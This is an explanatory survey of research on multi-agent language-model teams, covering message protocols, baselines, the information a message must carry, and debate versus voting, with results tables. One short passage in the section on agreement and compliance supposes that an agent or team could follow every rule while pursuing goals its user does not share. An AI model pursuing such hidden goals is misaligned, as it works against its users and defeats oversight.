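# How limits on communication affect the accuracy and reliability of teams of language-model agents

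## Kinds of communication constraint and how their effect is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs with its own context (the text it can read at a given moment), sends and receives messages, and may use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers combine agents into teams to write software, answer questions or handle customers' requests, hoping that the agents will divide the work or correct one another's mistakes. The agents usually write to each other in ordinary language, but a designer can restrict who writes to whom, when, about what and in what form. There are conflicting results on whether such restrictions make a team's answers better or worse, partly because of differences in what is compared.

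Suppose three agents are asked how a shop's final price compares with the original if the shop raises the price by 20 percent and then lowers the new price by 20 percent. The correct answer is 4 percent lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. At first, two agents answer correctly and the third says the price is unchanged.

Under free chat, the agents take turns and write what they like. One of the two correct agents may write out the multiplication and settle the disagreement. But the third agent may also write a fluent paragraph arguing that a rise and an equal cut cancel out, and another agent may switch to the wrong answer after reading it.

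Under a fixed message form, each agent fills in three slots: its answer, its confidence and one supporting calculation. The third agent now has to supply a calculation, which may expose the error. But an agent can't report a doubt that fits none of the slots.

When agents have no contact before a vote, each answers alone and a program counts the answers. In this example, the correct answer wins two to one. If two of the three agents had started out wrong, the vote would have returned the wrong answer, and the agents would have had no chance to correct it by exchanging messages.

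Each of these arrangements is a protocol. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol in computing as a set of rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. For a team that has to produce one answer, the protocol also includes the rule for choosing that answer, because a vote and a judge can produce different results from the same messages. Software agents used protocols before language models existed. In the early 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language gave each message between agents a type, such as "ask" or "tell". Those agents needed a fixed format to interpret each other's messages, but language models can read ordinary prose, so designers can now choose whether to use one.

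### Five things a constraint can limit

A communication constraint can limit who may send messages to whom, when, about what, in what form, and how much. Designers have rarely used most of these options, judging by *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 151 distinct designs from 141 studies of debate. In debate, which Du and colleagues described in 2023, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds.

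A protocol's topology is a graph of who can read whose messages, with an arrow from each agent to each of its readers. In 72.2 percent of the designs, every agent could read every other agent's messages. Most of the rest used a sparser network, such as a chain, in which each agent reads only its predecessor's messages, or a star, in which one agent collects messages from all the others.

Timing varied more, with agents speaking one after another in 42.4 percent of the designs, simultaneously within each round in 47.0 percent, and in a mix of the two in 8.0 percent. When agents speak in sequence, an early message can anchor later ones, but Motger and colleagues found that few studies controlled the order.

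Communication constraints can limit the content, form or amount of what agents share. One of the surveyed designs limits content by dividing the agents into groups and letting each agent read full answers from its own group but only the viewpoints of outsiders. For form, *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) distinguishes three levels: free text with no required fields; a few labelled fields (status, evidence, confidence, next step) that the agent fills in with ordinary sentences; and a machine-readable record whose fields accept only values from a finite list. The last level reduces ambiguity but leaves the least room for task-specific details. Designers can limit the amount by capping the length of each message or having another agent summarise it. Of the debate designs, 99.3 percent used natural language and 86.1 percent passed messages on word for word, with no limit on how much an agent had to read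 beyond what its context could hold.

These five limits can overlap in an experiment. A form with three slots, for example, also restricts what an agent can write about and roughly how much. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members each see part of a situation, varies the routing of messages and their form separately. On its game tasks, prescribing a form made messages much shorter and more uniform in length under both routing schemes tested, so any gain in score there could come from the form or from the shorter messages. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues instead sorts agent communication by who, whom, when, what and why.

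### Four baselines

Researchers measure the effect of a constraint as the difference between the constrained team's score and a comparison score, so the result depends on the choice of comparison. They use four comparisons, each of which measures something different.

Comparing restricted communication with free chat isolates the effect of the restriction, because the team, task and models stay the same and only the rules change. *CypherMAS* (2026), which tests whether agents can route requests through a network of other agents, compared free text with strict messages sent through a tool. Free text raised the mean success rate for seven of eleven models and lowered it for four. This kind of comparison can help a designer decide how agents should communicate, but not whether they should communicate at all.

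The natural baseline for that is no communication, where the agents work alone and a vote or some other rule combines their answers. In the price example the vote was already correct, so discussion could at best have matched it.

The third baseline is one agent that receives all the information. It is most useful when each team member holds facts that the others lack, because it shows how much the team loses by having to pass those facts in messages. When every agent sees the same question, as in the price example, this baseline is simply a single agent answering once.

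However, a single agent answering once uses far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than three agents talking for three rounds. The fourth baseline therefore gives one agent the same token budget as the whole team, to test whether using those tokens for one agent's reasoning works better than using them for communication. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison on questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams across several model families. The paper explains this result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Each hand-over between agents can therefore lose information about the task but cannot add any. By the same argument, a team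 may do better when a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context, or when the team's extra interactions use computation that was not counted. How to count that computation is disputed.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. In its experiments, a sender with a broad view of the task writes a short message to an executor, which must take the next step from a narrower view. The executor was always Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It received either no message, the sender's entire raw context, a message from a second copy of the same model, or a message from a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The scores below give the share of steps at which the executor chose both the right object to work on and the right type of action, not the share of correct final answers.

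| Benchmark (steps scored) | No message | Full context | Message from same model | Message from larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, code context (480) | .633 | .294 | .565 | .775 |
| ToolSandbox, tools with changing state (72) | .889 | .903 | .917 | .653 |
| τ-bench, customer service (72) | .139 | .167 | .167 | .139 |
| BFCL, function calling (100) | .980 | 1.00 | .910 | .750 |

On ContextBench, a message from the same model scores 27 points above the full context but 7 points below no message, so whether communication appears to help depends on the baseline. A message from the larger model beats both. On ToolSandbox, the larger sender lowers the executor's score by 24 points, while the same-model message beats no message by only two steps in 72, too few to support a conclusion. Giving one agent all the information does not guarantee the highest score. On ContextBench, the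 extra text cut the executor's score by more than half, though a model that copes better with long inputs might well reverse that result. The columns do not have equal budgets, since writing a message takes an additional model call.

Xie and colleagues also explain why a comparison with silence can be hard to interpret. Let R₀ be the executor's error rate without the message and R₁ its error rate with it. Let R₀* and R₁* be the lowest error rates that any executor of the same limited capacity could reach in the two cases. The gain from the message is A = R₀* − R₁*. What they call the protocol tax is the amount by which the message widens the gap between the actual executor and the best possible one: τ = (R₁ − R₁*) − (R₀ − R₀*). Subtracting the tax from the gain leaves

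A − τ = R₀ − R₁,

which is the improvement an experimenter observes. An improvement of zero can therefore mean that the message carried nothing useful, or that it carried something useful and the executor wasted it by misreading the format or following an irrelevant detail. Those two cases call for opposite repairs, and the score alone cannot tell them apart.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs, and how rarely it fails without any sign of failure in its output. Two systems can have the same accuracy but very different reliability.

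Two teams that each answer ten questions ten times can both get 80 of the 100 answers right in different ways. Team A might answer the same eight questions correctly in every run and always get the other two wrong, while team B answers each question correctly in eight of its ten runs. A user can find out which questions team A gets wrong and send them elsewhere, but this doesn't work for team B, because any of its answers may be wrong. If a job requires five correct runs in a row on one question, team A succeeds on eight of the ten questions, while team B succeeds on any given question with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

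Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this property as outcome consistency. The score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. Team A scores 1 because its p is 1 or 0 on every task, while team B, with a p of 0.8 on every task, scores 0.36. A system that failed every task in every run would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without accuracy figures.

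The other part of reliability concerns failures that nobody notices. Two teams might each give 20 wrong answers in 100. If the agents in one team disagree in 15 of those 20 cases, a supervisor who reviews every split vote will see those 15. If the agents in the other team all end on the same wrong answer in all 20 cases, which is wrong unanimity, the supervisor will see none of them. Discussion that brings agents to agreement also removes the disagreement that might have led someone to check the answer.

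Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only a little, and outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models. They tested single agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, so their results do not show whether a team would reduce or increase the variation between runs. The low consistency is still a reason to distrust any comparison of protocols that runs each condition only once.

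### Agreement, compliance and the design question

Writers on agent teams use "alignment" to mean at least two things. It can mean agreement, where the agents converge on a single answer or a shared understanding of the task, or compliance, where they follow the designer's rules. Either can occur without the other. For example, three agents may fill in every slot of a message form correctly and still give three different answers, or they may ignore the form and agree.

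Requiring agents to agree can reduce accuracy, because an agent with the correct answer may switch to a wrong one to reach consensus. It also uses more tokens or model calls, because the agents must keep exchanging messages until they converge. Of the 97 debate designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify a formal decision rule, 20.6 percent required consensus, and designers usually capped the number of rounds to keep the discussion from continuing indefinitely. Another 46.4 percent used majority voting, which does not require convergence.

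A required message format prevents a correct answer when it leaves out something the recipient needed, or when a program rejects a sound message for a formatting error. It can also raise or lower the number of model calls. On the chain network in *CypherMAS*, Qwen3.6-27B needed 549 calls with strict messages and 1,156 with free text, because wordy requests led to repeated rounds of confirmation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed nearly the same pattern. GLM-5.2 instead needed more calls with strict messages (1,248) than with free text (573).

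Neither sense concerns whether a model's values align with human values. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a set of stated constraints, and they leave value alignment outside their scope. They add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. A team that agrees and follows every rule of its protocol could also pursue such goals.

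*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) describes the design trade-off behind most experiments on communication constraints. Händler argued that a team given wide freedom can organise itself around a complex task but may stray from its purpose, while a tightly constrained team stays on course but may respond badly to unforeseen situations. He divided the architecture of agent teams into 12 aspects, including management of the communication protocol, and gave each aspect three levels of autonomy and three of alignment. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agents follow a fixed communication script. At the middle level, they choose among mechanisms the designer has prepared and adapt them. At the highest, they work out their own protocol for the task.

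Händler's alignment scale measures how far a user can adjust the system: not at all, before a run, or during it. It does not measure agreement or compliance, so a team whose designer has hard-coded every exchange ranks lowest, no matter how faithfully its agents comply. Händler places these controls in the layer where agents interact and treats the training of the underlying models separately.

Händler classified seven systems available in 2023, including AutoGPT, MetaGPT and CAMEL. All seven let the agents decide how to break a goal into tasks, but six used a fixed communication script, and MetaGPT allowed some adaptation. The agents therefore had much more freedom in how they did the work than in how they communicated. None of the systems let the user change the communication rules. Händler based his ratings on documentation, source code and hands-on use. He did not measure how often the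 systems were right, so his taxonomy does not rank the options by accuracy.

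## Theory of what messages must carry and what discussion can add

Extra information never makes a perfect reasoner's predictions worse on average, because the reasoner can always ignore it. A single message can still mislead. If a sensor is right 70 percent of the time, a reasoner that trusts it to exactly the right degree will still make worse predictions when the sensor is wrong than it would have made without it.

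Ideal agents would ignore anything useless, so if free chat lowers a team's accuracy, costs aside, the cause must be how the agents write and process messages. A communication constraint can harm even ideal agents, because it can stop them from sharing a fact that the answer depends on.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate these two kinds of harm using artificial tasks whose ideal predictions they could calculate exactly. They name three requirements for a message to help. Sufficiency means that the permitted messages can carry the information needed for the answer, selection means that the sender picks out the relevant facts, and utilization means that the recipient uses them correctly. Their agents were compressed versions of three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and they ran most conditions only once. When agents exchanged facts,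 they chose them by number and a program copied the values, so no agent could misquote a fact.

### Sufficiency: what a probability report leaves out

A compact protocol might let each agent report only a probability, which a program then combines. Suppose two agents must judge whether a warehouse delivered the type of connector a customer ordered. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, the other knows which type the warehouse delivered, and all four combinations are equally likely. The first agent sees an order for type A and reports a 50 percent chance of a match, because half of all deliveries are type A. The second agent also reports 50 percent, and both would have reported the same number whatever they had seen. Both reports are accurate given what each agent knows, but they give no information about whether the connectors match. If the agents had exchanged the connector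 types instead, either could have answered with certainty.

Chu and Shen score predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Let Y be the outcome, S the information that all agents share, U their private observations, and P* the list of exact probabilities that each agent's observations justify. The lowest average log loss that a forecaster can reach from given information is the conditional entropy H. The cost of sending probabilities in place of observations, which they call the reporting loss, is then

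Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

The last term, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the private observations would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already had every report. In the connector example, the first entropy is log 2, because the two outcomes are equally likely given the reports, and the second is zero. The reports therefore lose all the available information about the outcome, which is log 2, or one bit (about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms).

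The loss is zero if the private observations are independent of one another once the outcome and the shared information are fixed. For example, three agents might all see an inspection that is right 75 percent of the time, and then each read a different sensor that is right 70 percent of the time. Before any reading, a fault is as likely as not. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1, and each sensor multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Each agent therefore reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4 percent, exactly what one agent with all four readings would conclude. In Chu and Shen's version of this task, both Qwen models reached the ideal log loss of 0.440 with the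 corrected rule. Averaging the same reports gave 0.514, and multiplying them without the correction gave 0.560.

No rule for combining the reports can solve the connector problem. Chu and Shen extended it to orders that also specify a capacity and a temperature rating. With each of the three models, corrected pooling of probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final reader was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so better agents would not have helped. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules, so a program that always answered "incompatible" would have done about as well as the pooled reports.

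A further experiment varied the reporting loss across nine settings of another task. For Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty for pooling stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical value in every setting. Qwen3.5-9B followed the theory less closely. When it read all the facts, it returned an invalid prediction in 19 of 288 cases. With those counted as failures, pooling had the lower loss in six of the nine settings. Pooling can therefore do better when the model reading the facts is unreliable, even though it discards information, because a program combines the information instead of the model.

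### Selection: when it pays to ask first

Sending every fact is sufficient, but it may exceed the message limit, in which case the sender has to choose what to include. In the lookup problem, one agent holds a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of K error codes, and another agent knows which code has come up. If only the manual holder can send a message, that message has to cover every code. With fewer than K bits, at least two different manuals would produce the same message, and the other agent would make the wrong decision for one of them on any code where they differ. Even if occasional errors are allowed, the required length still grows in proportion to K. If the agent with the code sends the first message, it needs log₂ K bits, rounded up, to identify the code, and the reply needs one more. For 1,024 codes, this exchange takes 11 bits, compared with roughly 1,024 when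 only the manual holder sends a message.

Chu and Shen tested this on 100 manuals of 16 or 64 codes, with a limit of 64 tokens on all delivered messages. With both Qwen models, asking first produced correct answers for all 100 manuals. When a program that didn't know the code instead sent as many entries as would fit, the reader got 74 right. Many of those were guesses, because only seven entries fit and they included the requested one in only 29 cases. When everyone could see the code from the start, both protocols produced 100 correct answers, so the gain came from learning which entry mattered.

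The advantage of asking first disappeared when Chu and Shen wrote the manual more compactly. Each entry had taken several tokens, but hexadecimal notation fits four yes-or-no decisions into one character. A complete 64-entry table, together with the code, then took at most 33 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B answered all 50 sampled cases correctly with or without asking first. Asking had been worthwhile only because the original format used so many tokens to convey 64 bits.

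Asking first also fails if the agent does not ask. Gemma-4-E4B sent no code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and scored 35 with the query protocol against 37 without it. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. Qwen3.5-9B left out the code in 1 percent of cases at the 64-token limit and 6 percent at 1,024 tokens. It made 18 errors across the two protocols in which its agents spoke in turn, all after the code had gone missing. In 17 of these errors the reader assigned a probability of 0 or 1, so a supervisor who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed almost all of them.

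A poorly set limit can also make agents select facts badly. On the compatibility task, agents that spoke in turn answered 50 of 60 cases correctly with Qwen3.5-9B and 53 with Qwen3.5-27B. The first speaker had a limit of 21 tokens and instructions to send at most two facts. It held three relevant facts, which would have fit in 19 tokens. All the errors were in cases where a necessary fact was missing, and the same model answered each of those cases correctly when it received all the facts.

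### Utilization: reading what arrives

An agent can receive all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. A manual of 1,024 codes in hexadecimal fits into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens. With the same prompts and a limit of 32,768, it got all 25 right. The messages were sufficient both times, but under the lower limit the model did not always have enough computation to use them.

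Asking first also gave 25 of 25, with the shortest messages, at only 28 delivered tokens per case. However, it took three model calls and an average of 42,604 tokens of total computation, about eight times the roughly 5,095 used by the one-message protocol with the smaller reasoning allowance. A budget that counts only delivered messages would therefore wrongly rank asking first as the protocol that needs less computation.

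Xie and colleagues further divide failures of utilization into those where the recipient fails to extract the useful content and those where it extracts the content but still chooses the wrong action. They also prove that a shortened message can contain everything the next action depends on and still leave some limited reader with an error rate close to 50 percent, on a task where the same reader makes no errors from the raw context. The theorem establishes that such cases exist but not how common they are. By their analysis, a shortened message is better than the raw context when the reduction in protocol tax outweighs the loss from omitting information and being harder to read.

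### Why debate can leave expected correctness flat

In the tasks above, each agent knows something that the others don't, so messages can convey new facts, even if imperfectly. When all agents see the same question, messages bring no new facts. As *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) recounts, the data processing inequality then implies that discussion without an outside source cannot add information about the truth. But in a mathematics problem, the question already determines the answer. A mistaken agent lacks the right reasoning, which another agent's calculation might supply. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether agents can tell good reasoning from bad.

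*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as holding a positive weight for every possible answer. The weights determine how likely the agent is to give each answer. It draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then uses the probabilities to draw an answer. In each round, the agent reads the previous answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears.

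Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers will be correct. Adding these answers to the weights gives expected new weights of 6 and 4, which keeps the chance of being right at 60 percent. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 2 and the chance rises to 80 percent, while if only one does, they become 4 and 6 and it falls to 40 percent. Averaged over all possible runs, the gains and losses cancel. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

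The general argument has the same form. Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, A its total weight, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief of the agents that wrote them. Its expected belief after the round is

(pA + qn) / (A + n),

which equals p whenever q equals p. This condition holds when all agents start with the same weights and everyone reads everyone, and also when each agent reads only its own answers. It can fail in a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours and itself, because agents then see different answers and drift apart. Choi and colleagues conjecture that short debates in a ring stay close to a martingale anyway.

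The more important assumption is that agents count answers without evaluating the reasons for them. Each answer adds exactly one to a weight, whether it comes from a sound calculation or a well-worded mistake.

Choi and colleagues had five copies of one model either vote on their first answers or debate before voting. They ran this comparison with two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions and judgments of helpfulness. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

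| Protocol | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse network, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Central agent collects answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote had the highest average with both models, and longer debates lowered the score in the first two network designs. Much of debate's deficit with Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and five rounds of full debate scored 67. Debate did better on some benchmarks, such as commonsense questions, where two rounds of full debate with Qwen scored 85.7 percent against 83.0 for the vote, a difference of only eight questions in 300. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the vote and the debates scored within two points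 of each other.

Choi and colleagues also tracked individual agents' average accuracy across rounds and describe it as essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. For Qwen, accuracy moved by about one point or less on four benchmarks, but between rounds one and five it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic and from 77.4 to 72.9 percent on school mathematics. On arithmetic, agents scored 81.4 percent working alone and 54.0 percent in round one of the debate. If round one follows the first exchange of answers, as the paper's notation suggests, the largest drop came during that exchange, before the rounds described as flat. Neutral counting can't explain losses of this size, so on these tasks the agents may have given wrong messages more weight than correct ones.

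Whether debate or voting scored higher also depended on how agents had to format their answers. Using answer-extraction code from earlier debate research, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen scored 75.3 percent on school mathematics with debate and 67.0 percent with voting. When they required each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format that a program could read reliably, the scores rose to 88.7 percent with debate and 94.0 percent with voting.

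### Updates that favour correct answers

The martingale result no longer holds once correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 82.9 percent, compared with about 71 percent in ordinary debate and 76.9 percent from voting at the start. The correct answers are unknown in a real system, so the researchers also tried using the previous round's majority as a substitute. The average was 75.2 percent when agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and 75.8 percent when they switched to the majority answer 30 percent of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate but fell short of the initial vote. They seem to have worked mainly by preserving accuracy that the first vote had already achieved.

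Other theorists assume that agents prefer correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can outperform voting. In their model, agents infer the concept behind a question, and a response strongly consistent with the true concept raises expected correctness in the next round. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether correct responses are more persuasive.

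Confidence is one possible source of persuasive force. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents weight answers by a confidence score that increases with correctness. Starting with more varied answers also helps, but only by improving the chance of success before the debate begins. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the extra force comes from each agent's own critique of what it has read, and training is meant to bring these critiques closer to the truth.

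*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for debate to raise an agent's belief in the correct answer. Suppose the agent counts how often each answer appears, then adds weight to some answers because of the reasons offered for them. Its belief in the correct answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds the agent's current belief in it. An agent that is 40 percent sure of the correct answer gains if more than 40 percent of the extra weight goes to that answer, while one that is 90 percent sure gains only if more than 90 percent does. A stronger agent must therefore judge the reasons more accurately to benefit from debate.

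Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to reasons by giving them correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with every statement of the answer removed. Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B each read explanations for two sets of questions. In all four combinations of model and question set, the model favoured the right answer more after reading correct explanations than after reading incorrect ones. This contradicts the assumption that agents only count answers, at least for these two models. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not improve over rounds of debate, which fits the martingale account.

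Responding to good reasons still does not ensure a net gain over voting. Zhao and colleagues break the difference into three parts:

gain = correct minority answers recovered + new correct answers − correct votes spoiled.

Suppose a team of agents answers 100 questions by vote and gets 70 right. On 15 of the others, at least one agent had the correct answer but was outvoted, and on the remaining 15 no agent had it. If debate recovers six of the outvoted answers, finds one that no agent had, and turns 5 percent of the 70 correct answers into wrong ones, the team gains 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 questions. If it turns 10 percent of them into wrong ones, the gain is zero. A low rate of damage can cancel a high rate of recovery because the vote already gets most questions right.

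In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a final judge scored 76.5 percent on average when it read the agents' first answers and 78.5 percent after three rounds of debate. But on one set of mathematics problems, all four OLMo teams finished with a lower score than their initial vote, even though on 3 to 6 percent of the questions at least one agent had the correct answer but was outvoted.

### Shared errors and the value of another vote

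A vote improves on one agent because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Five independent agents that are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If four of the five agents copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. The average agent is right 70 percent of the time with or without copying, so copying is consistent with the martingale theorem, but it removes the 14-point gain from voting. Debate can therefore lower a team's score even if the average agent remains as accurate as before. Copying also makes every vote unanimous, even when the answer is wrong.

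Most teams fall between these two extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' correctness, with 0 for independent agents and 1 for perfect copies. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where n is the number of agents and p the accuracy of each. For independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Equating the two gives the effective number of independent votes:

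n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Adding agents brings this number closer to 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, but never above it. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is therefore two independent votes. At 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this limit to panels of language models that judge answers.

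The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, which is not enough to determine the majority's accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, its majority is wrong only when a shared cause pushes every member's chance of being right below one half. For example, if agents are right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 60 percent on the rest, their average accuracy is 70 percent and their correlation is about 0.05. That correlation caps the effective number at 21, but a large enough group will still be right on nearly every question. If the agents are instead all right on 70 percent of the questions and all wrong on the other 30 percent, their average accuracy is the same, but adding agents does not help.

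Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the idea to teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They mainly measured the variety of the answers, which also shrinks when agents agree on the correct one. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 debating agents gave answers about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each agent revised its own answer without reading the others', the answers were as varied as those of about 6 independent agents. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the equivalent number after debate was about 1.2, but the copies had agreed almost completely before debating, so forbidding discussion would have preserved very little independence.

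The loss of variety had little effect on accuracy. Debate and solitary revision differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points on all three tasks. On the arithmetic problems, both raised accuracy from about 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent, which suggests that the gain came mostly from trying again rather than from reading what the other agents wrote.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model the effect of limiting how many other agents each agent can read. If every message that carries the most common answer is equally likely to persuade a dissenter, agreement depends on the number of agents read multiplied by the number of rounds. Reading two others for six rounds should therefore produce about as much agreement as reading four for three rounds. In ten-agent teams on the arithmetic problems, agreement was 0.66 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, on a scale where 1 is full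 consensus. In this model, reading fewer agents slows conformity, and enough extra rounds will cancel that effect.

Changing which models were on the team had a larger effect than changing how they communicated. Teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the ceiling on effective team size from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* proposes giving agents different evidence instead, which makes their errors less alike and gives them facts to exchange. The team then also faces the problems of sufficiency, selection and utilization, which don't arise when all agents work from the same question.

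## Debate experiments in which all agents see the same question

According to the martingale argument, debate does not improve accuracy on average if agents only count one another's answers. Experiments in which all agents see the same question can test whether agents favour correct answers when they revise.

Comparing debate with solitary revision is useful, as well as comparing it with a vote on the first answers. In solitary revision, each agent reconsiders its own answer as often as a debater does but doesn't read the other agents' answers. Without this comparison, readers could credit debate with an improvement that came from reconsidering alone.

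### The procedure and its early results

Most of these experiments follow the procedure that Du and colleagues published in 2023, often with three agents:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasons.
2. A program sends each agent the other agents' latest responses, together with its own.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer with reasons.
4. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

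The agents revise at the same time, so in each round they read what the others wrote in the previous round. The prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), adapted from Du and colleagues, instructs each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine its own solution and theirs. It doesn't require agents to identify a specific error before changing their answers, or to agree with each other.

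Du and colleagues reported that debate improved the performance of the models of the time on arithmetic, strategic reasoning and factual questions. In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) re-tested several debate designs and found that they did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling several answers from one model and choosing the most common one. Some designs did much better after the researchers tuned settings such as how strongly the prompt encouraged agents to agree, so a design that does poorly with one prompt may do better with another.

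### Correct answers abandoned in mixed teams

Wynn and colleagues tested teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which differ widely in ability. They ran two rounds of debate on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the teams answered correctly by vote, before and after debate.

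| Team | Commonsense questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

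Debate lowered the scores of all ten teams on commonsense questions and of seven on general knowledge, but raised the scores of six on school mathematics. Many of these changes were within the margin of error, which was typically one to four points for each score. The team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent had larger losses, about seven or eight points on every benchmark, even though Llama was the stronger model and had the majority.

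The team with one of each model scored higher after debate on two of the three benchmarks. But GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 74.8, 82.6 and 93.2 percent, beating the team's scores from both before and after debate on every benchmark. Debate recovered some of the accuracy the team lost by including weaker models, but a designer who knew which model was strongest would have done better to use it alone.

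Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers from round to round. More agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a correct one. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. The researchers then told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. Agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers after this instruction, and in many cases they abandoned more.

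These counts do not measure how many agents would have changed their answers without seeing the others' answers. Asking an agent to update its answer may itself suggest that the old one was wrong. Separating the two effects requires a control in which each agent revises its answer alone.

### Ten agents, three rounds and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used this control and a second one. They built each team from ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. In the first of three rounds, the agents answered alone. In the next two, each debater read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and reasons, with each agent's reasons cut to 140 tokens.

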